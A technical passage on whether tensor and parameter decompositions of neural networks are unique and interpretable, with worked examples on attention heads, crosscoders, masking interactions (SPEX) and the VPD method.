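The uniqueness result also requires the two functions to be exactly equal. Kohn and colleagues mention *model stitching*, in which researchers connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. If two networks in an identifiable architecture compute the same function and have no redundant units, they can be stitched together just by reordering the neurons. Separately trained networks normally compute at least slightly different functions, so the result usually doesn't apply to them.

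An analyst can know a neuron's weights exactly without knowing what the neuron represents. A neuron whose weights are uniquely determined can still respond to several unrelated contexts. When features are in superposition, the neurons that these theorems identify are not the features the analyst is looking for.

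## Tensors that the analyst builds from activations and interactions

The weights of a bilinear layer form a tensor with three modes, and the network's arithmetic determines what each mode represents. In most other cases, the analyst builds the tensor by arranging activations, attention patterns or the effects of deleting parts of the input. The uniqueness theorems also hold for these tensors, but the choice of modes can change the rank and the components.

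### Meaningful and imposed modes

Some modes index things that are already separate in the network, such as attention heads, layers or token positions. An analyst can also create modes by *reshaping*, which splits one long index into several shorter ones. For example, the 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream can be arranged as a 64 × 64 grid. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, recommend reshaping weight matrices this way and decomposing the resulting tensors.

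Reshaping can change the rank completely. Number the rows and columns of the 4 × 4 identity matrix in binary, from 00 to 11, so that every entry has two row bits and two column bits. Then build a new matrix in which the first row bit and the first column bit together number the rows, and the two second bits number the columns:

```
identity matrix       after pairing the bits
  [ 1 0 0 0 ]             [ 1 0 0 1 ]
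  [ 0 1 0 0 ]             [ 0 0 0 0 ]
  [ 0 0 1 0 ]             [ 0 0 0 0 ]
  [ 0 0 0 1 ]             [ 1 0 0 1 ]
```

The identity has rank 4, the highest possible, but the matrix on the right has rank 1. The 4 × 4 identity is therefore a single *Kronecker product*, formed by replacing each entry of a 2 × 2 identity with that entry times another 2 × 2 identity. Pairing the bits of the right-hand matrix gives back the identity, so a matrix of rank 1 can need four Kronecker terms. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that a matrix has a separate Kronecker rank for every way of choosing the shapes of the two factors.

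The number of Kronecker terms also depends on how the neurons are numbered. If we swap the last two rows of the 4 × 4 identity, its matrix rank is still 4, but it needs two Kronecker terms instead of one. Renumbering the neurons in an ordinary mode only reorders the entries of each factor vector. If the analyst has split that mode in two, the same renumbering can mix the two new modes, and the guarantees about changes of basis no longer cover it. Tarasov and colleagues describe EinSort, a compression method that exploits this effect by sorting a matrix's entries before decomposing it, because the sorted matrix has a much better low-rank approximation.

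Hamreras and colleagues suggest that the internal indices of such decompositions carry features and could help with interpretability. They also note that an analyst can insert a matrix and its inverse on any internal index without changing the weights. As with matrix factors, the directions along an internal index are therefore arbitrary until some further assumption fixes them.

Even a mode with a clear meaning doesn't guarantee meaningful factors. According to Tarasov and colleagues, the factors of an embedding or activation tensor do not automatically correspond to topics or syntactic roles. But if the tensor is a table of probabilities and the factors are all non-negative and suitably normalised, a CP decomposition is exactly a model with one hidden class variable. Most decompositions of language models do not meet these conditions.

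### Attention heads as block terms

An attention layer shows what an analyst gains by keeping meaningful modes apart. Each head h has a pattern, in which the number a_ts is the weight that token t gives to token s. It also has an output-value matrix W_h, which determines what the head writes into the residual stream for a given input vector. Leaving out constants, the layer adds

y_t = Σ_h Σ_s (a_h)_ts W_h x_s

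to the vector of token t. If we hold the patterns fixed, this is a linear map with one coefficient for each pair of tokens, each output coordinate and each input coordinate.

Suppose the analyst flattens every W_h into one long row. The coefficients then form a matrix with token pairs as rows, and the heads give a factorisation of it. Like any matrix factorisation, it has rivals. For two heads,

a₁ ∘ W₁ + a₂ ∘ W₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂) ∘ 2W₁ + a₂ ∘ (W₂ − W₁)

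The average of two attention patterns is also a valid attention pattern, because its weights are non-negative and add up to 1 for each token. An analyst with only the flattened matrix could not tell which pair of heads was the real one.

Keeping the input and output coordinates as separate modes rules out the rival decomposition. A head of size 128 first maps the input down to 128 numbers, so its W_h has rank at most 128. The layer is therefore a block-term decomposition in which each head contributes a matrix of limited rank times a vector. W₂ − W₁ generally has rank 256, which is too high for a single head.

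De Lathauwer's simplest condition is enough to guarantee that no other decomposition into heads exists. For a layer with 6 heads of size 128 and a residual stream of width 768, it requires that no two attention patterns be proportional, that the heads' 6 × 128 = 768 output directions be linearly independent, and that their 768 input directions be linearly independent too. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 independent directions, so this layer is at the limit. An analyst can confirm both kinds of independence by checking that two 768 × 768 weight matrices are invertible.

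A two-token prompt is enough to separate the heads if each gives a different attention weight from the second token to the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the map from the first token to itself is the sum of the W_h. If head h attends from the second token to the first with weight p_h, the map from the first token to the second is the sum of the p_h W_h. Multiplying the second map by the inverse of the first gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are the six attention weights, each repeated 128 times. The eigenvectors for each weight give the output directions of the corresponding head. Noise would make two heads with nearly equal weights hard to separate, but a longer prompt provides more token pairs on which their weights can differ.

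The result determines each W_h as a whole, but not the axes inside the head. It also depends on the architecture. In *grouped-query attention*, which Llama 3.1 and many other models use, several heads share the matrix that maps the input down to 128 numbers. The W_h of two such heads then differ by a matrix of rank at most 128, so the rival pair above is allowed, and heads in the same group can mix freely.

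Researchers who compress attention layers usually stack the heads' weights along a head mode and use a Tucker decomposition. *TensorLLM* (2025) gives all the heads in a layer the same factor matrices and each head its own core. *Tucker Attention* (2026) describes several existing weight-sharing methods, including grouped-query attention, as special cases of one Tucker format. These decompositions find subspaces the heads share, but not particular directions within them.

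The unique parts here are the heads the analyst already had, just as the unique parts of a bilinear layer are its hidden units. The theorem rules out any other set of six rank-128 heads that computes the same map. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cites many studies in which individual heads do not correspond to single interpretable computations, so some researchers look for parts that span several heads (see "Splitting the weight matrices of language models into rank-one parts").

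### Does proportional change hold for activations?

An analyst can stack activations into a tensor of inputs by neurons by layers, or use positions or conditions in place of layers. To decompose the tensor, the analyst has to assume that each feature keeps the same pattern over inputs and the same direction over neurons, and that only its strength changes across layers, positions or conditions.

With layers as the third mode, the assumption fails for MLP neurons, because a neuron's index in one layer is unrelated to the same index in the next. The residual stream is a better candidate, because every layer reads from it and adds to it in the same coordinates. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged from layer to layer. But *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that in Llama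 3.1 8B, the whole residual-stream vector changes direction more between successive lower layers than between later ones. This could mean that features rotate, or only that new ones appear.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that in some model families, adjacent layers tend to write opposing vectors through the first two thirds of the network. This is compatible with a CP model as long as the second layer writes along the same direction as the first, because a CP model lets a feature's strength fall or change sign.

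A feature that does rotate causes trouble. Suppose a single feature has strengths z over the inputs and points along (1, 0) in layer 1 and along (0, 1) in layer 2. Its part of the tensor is

z ∘ (1,0) ∘ (1,0) + z ∘ (0,1) ∘ (0,1)

so a CP decomposition counts it as two components. They share the vector z, so they aren't even unique. A block-term decomposition can keep the feature in one piece, as z times a matrix of neurons by layers. But De Lathauwer's simplest condition requires the ranks of all these matrices to add up to no more than the number of layers. With 12 layers, that allows only six features that each rotate within a plane.

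An index that runs over token positions can group unrelated tokens, because position 7 may hold a verb in one prompt and a comma in the next. Prompts written to a fixed template avoid this. The safest third mode is probably a set of conditions that the analyst designs, such as several instructions placed before the same text, because they can be chosen to make features vary in strength. The features' directions may also change across conditions, so the assumption that they stay fixed still needs a test, such as split halves.

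### PARAFAC2

Harshman devised a looser model, PARAFAC2, for speech data in which one factor was almost the same in every slice but not exactly. As *Tracing Network Evolution Using the PARAFAC2 Model* (2019) sets it out, slice k is

X_k = A D_k B_kᵀ

where the matrix B_k may differ from slice to slice, but B_kᵀB_k must always be the same. The vectors in B_k can therefore rotate together, while their lengths and the angles between them stay fixed.

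If the third mode is layers and B_k holds directions over neurons, this allows the whole set of features to rotate from one layer to the next. The neurons in each layer can also be numbered in any order, because reordering coordinates preserves lengths and angles. A single feature can rotate while the others stay fixed, but only if its angle to each of them stays the same. In the usual formulation, which *Nonnegative PARAFAC2* (2018) writes out, each B_k is a matrix with r orthonormal columns times a fixed r × r matrix. Each layer must then have at least r neurons, which excludes superposition.

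The slices may also have different sizes, so the changing mode can be tokens in prompts of different lengths. *Modeling and Mining Multi-Aspect Graphs With Scalable Streaming Tensor Decomposition* (2022) describes a similar use in chemistry, where the same substance leaves a chromatography column at slightly different times in different samples. The constraint is less plausible for text, because it requires any two features to overlap across tokens to the same degree in every prompt. A pair that occurs on the same words in one prompt could never occur on separate words in another.

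The extra freedom also means that PARAFAC2 needs more data. Because B_k can rotate, the only information in a slice is X_kX_kᵀ, which equals A D_k H D_k Aᵀ, where H is the shared matrix B_kᵀB_k. With two features, A is a 2 × 2 matrix, and two slices supply six numbers, three from each symmetric matrix. The seven unknowns are the four entries of A, one angle in H and the two strengths in the second slice. PARAFAC2 therefore needs at least three slices, while two are enough for a CP decomposition.

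### Recordings from brains

The most developed work on tensors of activations comes from neuroscience. Neuroscientists record many neurons while an animal repeats a task, which gives a tensor whose three modes are neuron, time within a trial, and trial. They call its CP decomposition *tensor component analysis*, or TCA. The experiment defines all three modes, since the neurons are the same throughout and every trial follows the same course.

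Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that tensor component analysis (TCA) assumes too much by giving each component one set of neuron weights, one time course and one strength per trial. In many brain areas, neurons fire in sequence, so each neuron has its own time course. In other areas, the neurons that respond to a stimulus gradually change as the animal learns.

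The sliceTCA method replaces the three vectors of a component with one vector and one matrix. A component can have fixed neuron weights and a time course that varies freely between trials, a fixed time course and neuron weights that change between trials, or a fixed pattern of neurons over time that varies only in strength between trials. A single model can combine all three types.

In recordings from the cerebellum and premotor cortex of mice, sliceTCA needed six components to match the fit of 18 TCA components. In recordings of 182 neurons from monkeys reaching for targets, the type of component greatly affected how well Pellegrino and colleagues could predict hand movement on single trials. Twelve components with fixed patterns of neurons over time predicted it significantly better than 12 TCA components, which in turn did better than a matrix factorisation with fixed neuron weights. The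 same activity can thus yield quite different factors depending on which modes the model ties together, and here the animal's behaviour provided an independent way to choose between models.

SliceTCA decompositions are not unique. If all the components are of one type, the model is a factorisation of the flattened tensor, and any invertible matrix M can mix them. Terms can also move between components of different types. Suppose one component is u ∘ S, with neuron weights u, and another is v ∘ Q, with trial weights v. For any time course w, adding v ∘ w to the matrix S and subtracting u ∘ w from the matrix Q leaves the total unchanged. Pellegrino and colleagues restore uniqueness by minimising two further quantities after the fit. They prove that the solution is unique if each step has a unique minimum, but as with the SVD, the result partly reflects the criteria they chose.

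Pellegrino and colleagues also align their trials before the analysis, stretching or trimming each one so that events such as the start of a movement fall at the same time. A language model has no obvious equivalent of a trial, because running it twice on the same prompt gives the same activations apart from small numerical differences. The variation has to come from different prompts, whose tokens the analyst must then align.

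### Uses on language models

Tarasov and colleagues call interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensor methods for language models, and most work on activations so far has been for prediction. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, try to detect false answers from a model's activations in nine middle layers. They replace the token mode with summaries, such as each coordinate's maximum over the tokens, because answers differ in length. They then use the higher-order SVD, without labels, to find a few shared directions over layers and over coordinates, and train a small classifier on the compressed result.

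Sharma and colleagues report better detection than recent methods on two models and four sets of questions. The subspaces are enough for detection, but the method is less suited to finding features. The maximum of a sum is not the sum of the maxima, so even if the activations were an exact sum of features, the summaries would not be. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used CP factors of a tensor of prompts by tokens by coordinates to help a classifier recognise jailbreak prompts. They caution that a layer in which jailbreak prompts are easy to separate from other prompts need not cause the behaviour.

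Subspaces seem to be stable across samples. *Tucker Bottleneck Attention for Multi-Dimensional Sequence Modeling* (2026) fitted Tucker factors to the activations of transformers trained on video, using 128 samples. The same factors reconstructed 128 new samples almost as well as factors fitted to each new sample separately. The gap was slightly larger for driving scenes, which are more varied.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced *crosscoders*, a variant of sparse autoencoders used to find features across layers. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token but a separate direction in every layer, so features can rotate from one layer to the next (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). But this amounts to flattening neurons and layers into a single mode, so the crosscoder is a matrix factorisation,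 and only sparsity distinguishes between its solutions.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that crosscoder features depend on fewer layers than the lengths of their direction vectors suggest. On a scale from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all eight layers equally), the features scored above 7 based on those lengths. But the average score was only about 2 when based on how much each feature's strength changed after removing each layer's activations in turn.

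The new version of the crosscoder stacks its weights into a tensor of coordinates by features by layers and requires this tensor to have a low-rank form, which ties the layers together. Training also hides random layers, which penalises features that rely on just one layer. On four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, the new version roughly doubled the average dependence score and cut the reconstruction error by 25–50%. A language model also judged 3 to 13 times as many features to have a coherent meaning.

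These gains don't come from a uniqueness theorem. Mixing the features with an invertible matrix M changes the weight tensor in only one mode, so its rank stays the same and the low-rank form doesn't rule out any M. Sparsity and the random hiding of layers therefore have to single out the features.

### Directions with a known structure

An analyst can also use feature labels as the modes of a tensor. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its activations contain a linear direction for each combination of the 64 squares and three states: empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's piece. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats these 192 directions as a tensor of squares by states by coordinates. Lee and colleagues train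 a probe that reads the board through one vector per square and one vector per state. Another version uses separate vectors for rows and columns.

Both versions recover the board state almost perfectly, but part of that accuracy follows from the dimensions chosen. The probe only compares the scores of the three states, so using two dimensions for the states loses no information. With eight dimensions each for rows and columns, the second version can represent any set of directions for the 64 squares, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model splits the board into rows and columns. Using 52 dimensions for the squares instead of 64 does constrain the probe, but only mildly.

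The shape formed by the vectors for the board's squares is better evidence for shared structure. It shows the order of the rows and columns, although the probe was given no map of the board. Since the format is a Tucker decomposition, these vectors are unique at best up to an invertible matrix, which could stretch or shear the shape. Lee and colleagues also edited single squares of the model's internal board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match, with almost no errors. Edits along the original 192 directions worked equally well, so this experiment doesn't favour the tensor account.

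### Interactions from masking

An analyst can also build a tensor without looking inside the network, by hiding parts of the input and recording the output. Let f(S) be the model's score when only the parts in a set S are visible. In a film review, suppose the phrase "never fails" contributes as follows:

| Visible words | Positive score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 |
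| both | 3 |

The *Möbius interaction* of a set is what remains after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. For the pair "never" and "fails", it is 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 6. The *Shapley value* of a word is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. This gives −1 + 3 = 2 for "never" and −2 + 3 = 1 for "fails". Both values are positive, although each word has a negative effect by itself. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this phrase to show why scores for single words can mislead.

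The interactions of all triples of parts can be arranged in a symmetric tensor of order three, where entry ijk is the interaction of parts i, j and k. A component of this tensor would be a weighted group of words that interact. But hiding a word twice is the same as hiding it once, so entries with a repeated index, such as iij, have no measured value. Derivative tensors don't have this gap, because a function can be differentiated twice with respect to the same variable.

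How the analyst fills the gap changes the rank. Take three words whose only interaction is a triple one of size 1. The six entries in which all the indices differ are 1, and the other 21 are undefined. If the analyst sets those to 1 as well, the tensor is (1,1,1) ∘ (1,1,1) ∘ (1,1,1), with rank 1. If the analyst sets them to 0, it takes four components, because the tensor then corresponds to the polynomial 6xyz, and

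24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³

Like the pair of squares that make up a bilinear hidden unit, these cubes aren't unique.

The example also shows that sparsity and low rank are different properties. A single triple interaction is as sparse as possible, yet its tensor has rank 4 when the undefined entries are set to zero. A rank-one tensor with equal weights on 100 words has 161,700 non-zero triple interactions. An analyst who expects a few specific combinations of words should look for sparsity, and one who expects broad groups of interchangeable words should look for low rank.

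### How many queries it takes

An input with n parts has 2ⁿ possible masks, or about 10³⁰ for 100 words. Measuring every interaction of up to three parts still takes 166,751 calls to the model for 100 words and about 167 million for 1,000. Those masks leave at most three words visible, so the masked inputs are very unlike ordinary text.

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, reduces the number by assuming that few interactions matter. It works with Fourier coefficients F(T), defined by

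f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

where |S∩T| is the number of parts that S and T have in common. SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into groups, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. It then repeats the measurements with certain parts switched between hidden and visible. This flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which parts belong to its set T. The pattern of flips spells out that set in an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify it even when the outputs are noisy. With Kang and colleagues' settings, 1,000 parts take roughly 38,000 calls.

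The Fourier form is also less sensitive to noise. A Möbius interaction of five parts adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors, the interaction's typical error is about 5.7 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so the errors tend to cancel. After the fit, simple formulas convert the Fourier coefficients into Möbius interactions or Shapley values.

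On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random masks up to 20% better than methods that score parts one at a time. In one test, people had marked the several sentences needed to answer each question. For a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three marked sentences. Kang and colleagues also altered a trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction among both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

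*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many calls for the same accuracy. It relies on the observation that when a large coefficient involves several parts, the coefficients for smaller subsets of those parts are usually large too. More than 80% of the subsets made by removing one part also had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits them to the masked outputs and reads the coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy.

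This nesting may be partly due to the Fourier form. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three particular words are all visible and 0 otherwise. The model has a single Möbius interaction, among all three words, but all eight Fourier coefficients for subsets of those words have size 1/8. Nested Fourier coefficients are a good reason to use trees, but they don't show that the smaller groups have effects of their own.

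### What the mask puts in place of a part

Every interaction also depends on what replaces a hidden part. Suppose a score is the product x₁x₂x₃ and each part has the value 1 when visible. If a hidden part has the value 0, the only non-zero Möbius coefficient is the one for the triple. If a hidden part has the value ½, all eight coefficients equal 1/8, including the one for the empty set, even though the function is the same. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues replace hidden words with a mask token. Deleting the words or substituting others could give different interactions.

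Once the analyst has chosen the parts and the replacement, the complete set of coefficients is unique because the transform that produces them has an inverse, so no tensor theorem is needed. The input parts act as a fixed basis, so there is no M to choose, and the method can't discover better parts than the ones it starts with. With far fewer than 2ⁿ measurements, the coefficients are only estimates, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. ProxySPEX performs worse if the interactions are sparse but not nested.

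Butler and colleagues applied the same approach inside a network, with attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the parts and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions as the score. They took three layers at a time, from the beginning, middle and end of the model. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in the later layers. By taking these interactions into account, they could also remove more heads for a given loss of accuracy than by scoring each head separately. They hid a head by setting its output to zero, a value that later layers may rarely encounter in normal use. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts would also be reasonable and could give different interactions.

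## Splitting the weight matrices of language models into rank-one parts

Neurons and attention heads are the parts a network's designer gave it, and many of them take part in several unrelated computations. Parameter decomposition looks for better parts by splitting the trained weight matrices themselves. Current methods write each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called *subcomponents*:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

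Subcomponent c takes the inner product of the incoming vector with v_c, multiplies u_c by the result, and adds it to the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, just as features in superposition outnumber dimensions.

### Many sums for one matrix

If u_c and v_c are the columns of U and V, then W = UVᵀ, so the factors are as ambiguous as those of any other matrix. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) makes this point about low-rank weight matrices.

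Extra subcomponents add more freedom. The 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of (1,0) ∘ (1,0) and (0,1) ∘ (0,1), and any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors works too. It is also two thirds of the sum of three such products if the three unit vectors are 120° apart, and these vectors can be rotated together by any angle. W is the same for all of these sums, so choosing one takes further requirements.

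### What VPD requires

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, introduced a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) with four requirements.

The simplest requirement is faithfulness, which means the subcomponents of each matrix must add up to the original matrix. Any difference goes into a leftover matrix, which training keeps small.

VPD is also designed to use few subcomponents at each token. A separate network outputs a *gate* g_tc between 0 and 1 for every token t and subcomponent c, where 1 means the model needs the subcomponent at that token and 0 means it doesn't. Training penalises the sum of |g_tc|^p and gradually lowers p from 2 to 0.4, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the non-zero gates.

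To check the gates, VPD changes the strength of the subcomponents and compares the model's output with the original. The new strength is

m_tc = g_tc + (1 − g_tc) r_tc

where r_tc can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with a gate of 1 stays at full strength, while one with a gate of 0 can have any strength at all. The output should stay almost the same for every choice of r. Nobody can test every choice, so VPD tries random ones, along with ones that an adversary has optimised to do as much damage as possible.

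This is stricter than removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once. If two subcomponents have effects that cancel, the model works without both but not without just one, so VPD counts both as needed. The stricter test also rules out a kind of cheating in which a decomposition has a separate subcomponent for every text, which reproduces the right output on that text and has a gate of 0 on all others. Under VPD's test, the subcomponents for other texts can come on at any strength, which would ruin the output.

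The remaining requirement is simplicity. A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two circuits. If both write along u and they read along v₁ and v₂, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ also has rank one. When the circuits are never used on the same token, separating them leaves the number of active subcomponents unchanged, so counting active subcomponents gives no reason to do it. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is active on s tokens of a batch. Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty is 4,609 for one subcomponent active on 512 tokens, but 4,099 in total for two active on 256 tokens each.

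Its predecessor, SPD, used random strengths without an adversary and did not penalize frequent use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered them in every case. Christensen and Smith's *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers. Their main test was a two-layer model that had learned to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. SPD found one active subcomponent in each of five of the model's six query, key and value matrices, and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens. This matched the two-step circuit they expected.

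### Gates as a third mode

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe the weights in use one token at a time. If every unneeded subcomponent is fully off, the matrix at token t is

W_t = Σ_c g_tc u_c v_cᵀ = U diag(g_t) Vᵀ

An analyst can also stack these matrices into a tensor whose modes are outputs, inputs and tokens. The formula is then a CP decomposition with the gates as its third factor matrix, the same form as Harshman's X_k = A D_k Bᵀ. The gates appear to add a third mode to a two-mode matrix, and if they vary enough, the uniqueness theorems apply.

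However, the network contains no such tensor. It uses the same W at every token, and a second network, trained together with the subcomponents, produces the gates. In VPD's main experiment, the published dimensions imply that this gate network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Its inputs are activations from every layer and every token, including later tokens that the language model cannot use. Different subcomponents would have different gates and therefore give a different tensor. Kruskal's theorem can show that each tensor has only one decomposition, but it doesn't limit how many tensors the analyst could have built.

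A tiny network shows that this can happen even if training is perfect. It has one layer, which copies two numbers, so W is the 2 × 2 identity. Its inputs are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), all equally common. Here are two accounts of it, with the write vector of each subcomponent first:

| Subcomponent | Input (1,0) | Input (0,1) | Input (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A: (1,0) ∘ (1,0) | on | off | on |
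| Account A: (0,1) ∘ (0,1) | off | on | on |
| Account B: (1,0) ∘ (1,−1) | on | on | off |
| Account B: (1,1) ∘ (0,1) | off | on | on |

In account A, the network copies each number separately. In account B, one subcomponent writes the second number to both outputs, and the other adds the difference between the two numbers to the first output.

Both accounts add up to W. Whenever a subcomponent is off, its read vector is perpendicular to the input, so it contributes nothing at any strength and an adversary can't exploit it. Each account has two subcomponents, and each subcomponent is on for two of the three inputs, so both accounts have four gates on and VPD's penalties are equal. No exact account can score better, because W needs at least two subcomponents and each must be on for at least two inputs, since a non-zero read vector can be perpendicular to only one of them. By symmetry, there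 is a third account with the same score.

The gated tensors of A and B both have k-ranks of 2, 2 and 2, which satisfy Kruskal's condition. Each account is therefore the only two-component decomposition of its own tensor, but VPD's requirements are still not enough to choose between them.

### Circuits that are always in use together

Gates that vary too little cause a different problem. Suppose two subcomponents have the same gate g_t at every token. Together they contribute

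g_t (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ)

The matrix in brackets generally has rank two, so only the block as a whole can be unique, as with the circular feature in "What Tucker and block-term decompositions determine". The same is true if one gate is always a fixed multiple of the other.

VPD's test of different strengths doesn't separate them either. Both subcomponents stay at full strength where both gates are 1. Where both gates are 0, v₁ and v₂ may both be perpendicular to the input, in which case every mixture of them is too.

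Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues noticed the same exception by reasoning about the training loss. In the discussion below their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether the method depends on circuits being rare. They replied that VPD can find parts used at nearly every token, but would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all used at every token. In theory, it should be able to separate circuits that are merely common, because doing so would lower the loss, unless they are "perfectly correlated in when they're used".

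An optional last step in VPD groups subcomponents that tend to be active together, including ones from different matrices. Its rule favours merging two subcomponents that are always active together, which is sensible because only their sum could be unique. The VPD researchers rarely used this step, since most subcomponents seemed interpretable without it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, save computing time by recovering only the parts that process a chosen set of texts. This keeps only some of the tokens in the gated tensor. Two circuits used at different times across all text may always occur together in the chosen texts, so the analyst loses the information that would separate them.

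### Why more tokens don't raise Kruskal's limit

The attention output matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. One decomposition described below splits it into 36,864 subcomponents, nine times its number of rows. Suppose somebody supplied the gated tensor for this matrix. With r subcomponents, the k-ranks of U and V are at most 4,096, and the k-rank of the gates is at most r, however many tokens there are. Kruskal's condition then requires

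4,096 + 4,096 + r ≥ 2r + 2

so r can be at most 8,190. For 36,864 subcomponents, the k-ranks add up to at most 45,056, and the condition requires 73,730. Lovitz and Petrov's weaker condition has the same limit, because it must also hold for the group that contains all the subcomponents.

The decomposition could still be unique. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013), in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors*, prove uniqueness under several weaker conditions, some for particular tensors and some for almost all. If the gates are linearly independent, which takes at least 36,864 tokens, the gated matrices span the same space as the subcomponents. The decomposition is then unique if that space contains no other rank-one matrices, which is true for almost all choices of subcomponents when r is at most 4,095², or about 16.8 million.

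VPD's experiment stays within Kruskal's limit. Its 768 × 768 attention matrices have 512 or 1,024 subcomponents each, below the limit of 1,534, and its MLP matrices have 3,072 or 3,584, below the limit of 3,838. The main obstacle to uniqueness is therefore the lack of a tensor, not the number of components.

### A decomposed language model

The experiment used a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were "alive", meaning their average gate was above one in a million. On average, 205 were active at each token, or 2.1% of those alive.

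The number of alive subcomponents varies a lot between matrices. In the second layer, the query matrix had 15 and the value matrix had 226. Fifteen rank-one matrices add up to a matrix of rank at most 15, so if the query matrix has a higher rank, the rest of it must lie in subcomponents that the gates almost never mark as needed, or in the leftover matrix. Faithfulness alone therefore barely constrains the 15 subcomponents that an analyst would study. The test of different strengths constrains them more, because it requires everything else in the matrix to have little effect on the model's output on real text.

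Every query and key subcomponent in that layer spanned more than one attention head. One query subcomponent was active at 97% of tokens and one key subcomponent at almost all of them. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query subcomponent greatly weakened that attention. These findings are compatible with the uniqueness of heads as block terms, because VPD splits the query, key, value and output matrices separately into rank-one parts, which can span several heads.

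The decomposed model's prediction loss depends on which subcomponents are on:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss (lower is better) | Share of the original's training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with a non-zero gate | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the subcomponents that the gates mark as needed therefore gives a model that performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. The adversary does much more damage. The average divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25.3 after 160, so the decomposition passes the test only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues would like it to be more robust, but not completely robust, because inactive circuits in superposition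 each add a little noise, and an unrestricted adversary could keep all the noise that pushes in one direction and remove the rest. They don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

The number of parts was more stable. Four runs that started with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents all ended with 6,500 to 7,000 alive, counted in a slightly different way. By comparison, *transcoders*, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, used almost all their extra capacity, often by dividing one feature into several narrower ones. In VPD, if a subcomponent is split in half, both halves are needed at the same tokens, which nearly doubles the penalty.

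### Whether separate runs find the same parts

If only one set of subcomponents could meet VPD's requirements, and training always met them, runs with different random seeds would produce the same subcomponents. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues compared five runs by matching each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another and averaging the cosine similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity of the best match |
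|---|---|
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| The same matrices before training | 0.01 |
| VPD, write vectors only | 0.48 |
| VPD, read vectors only | 0.52 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on the local error of each layer | 0.81 |

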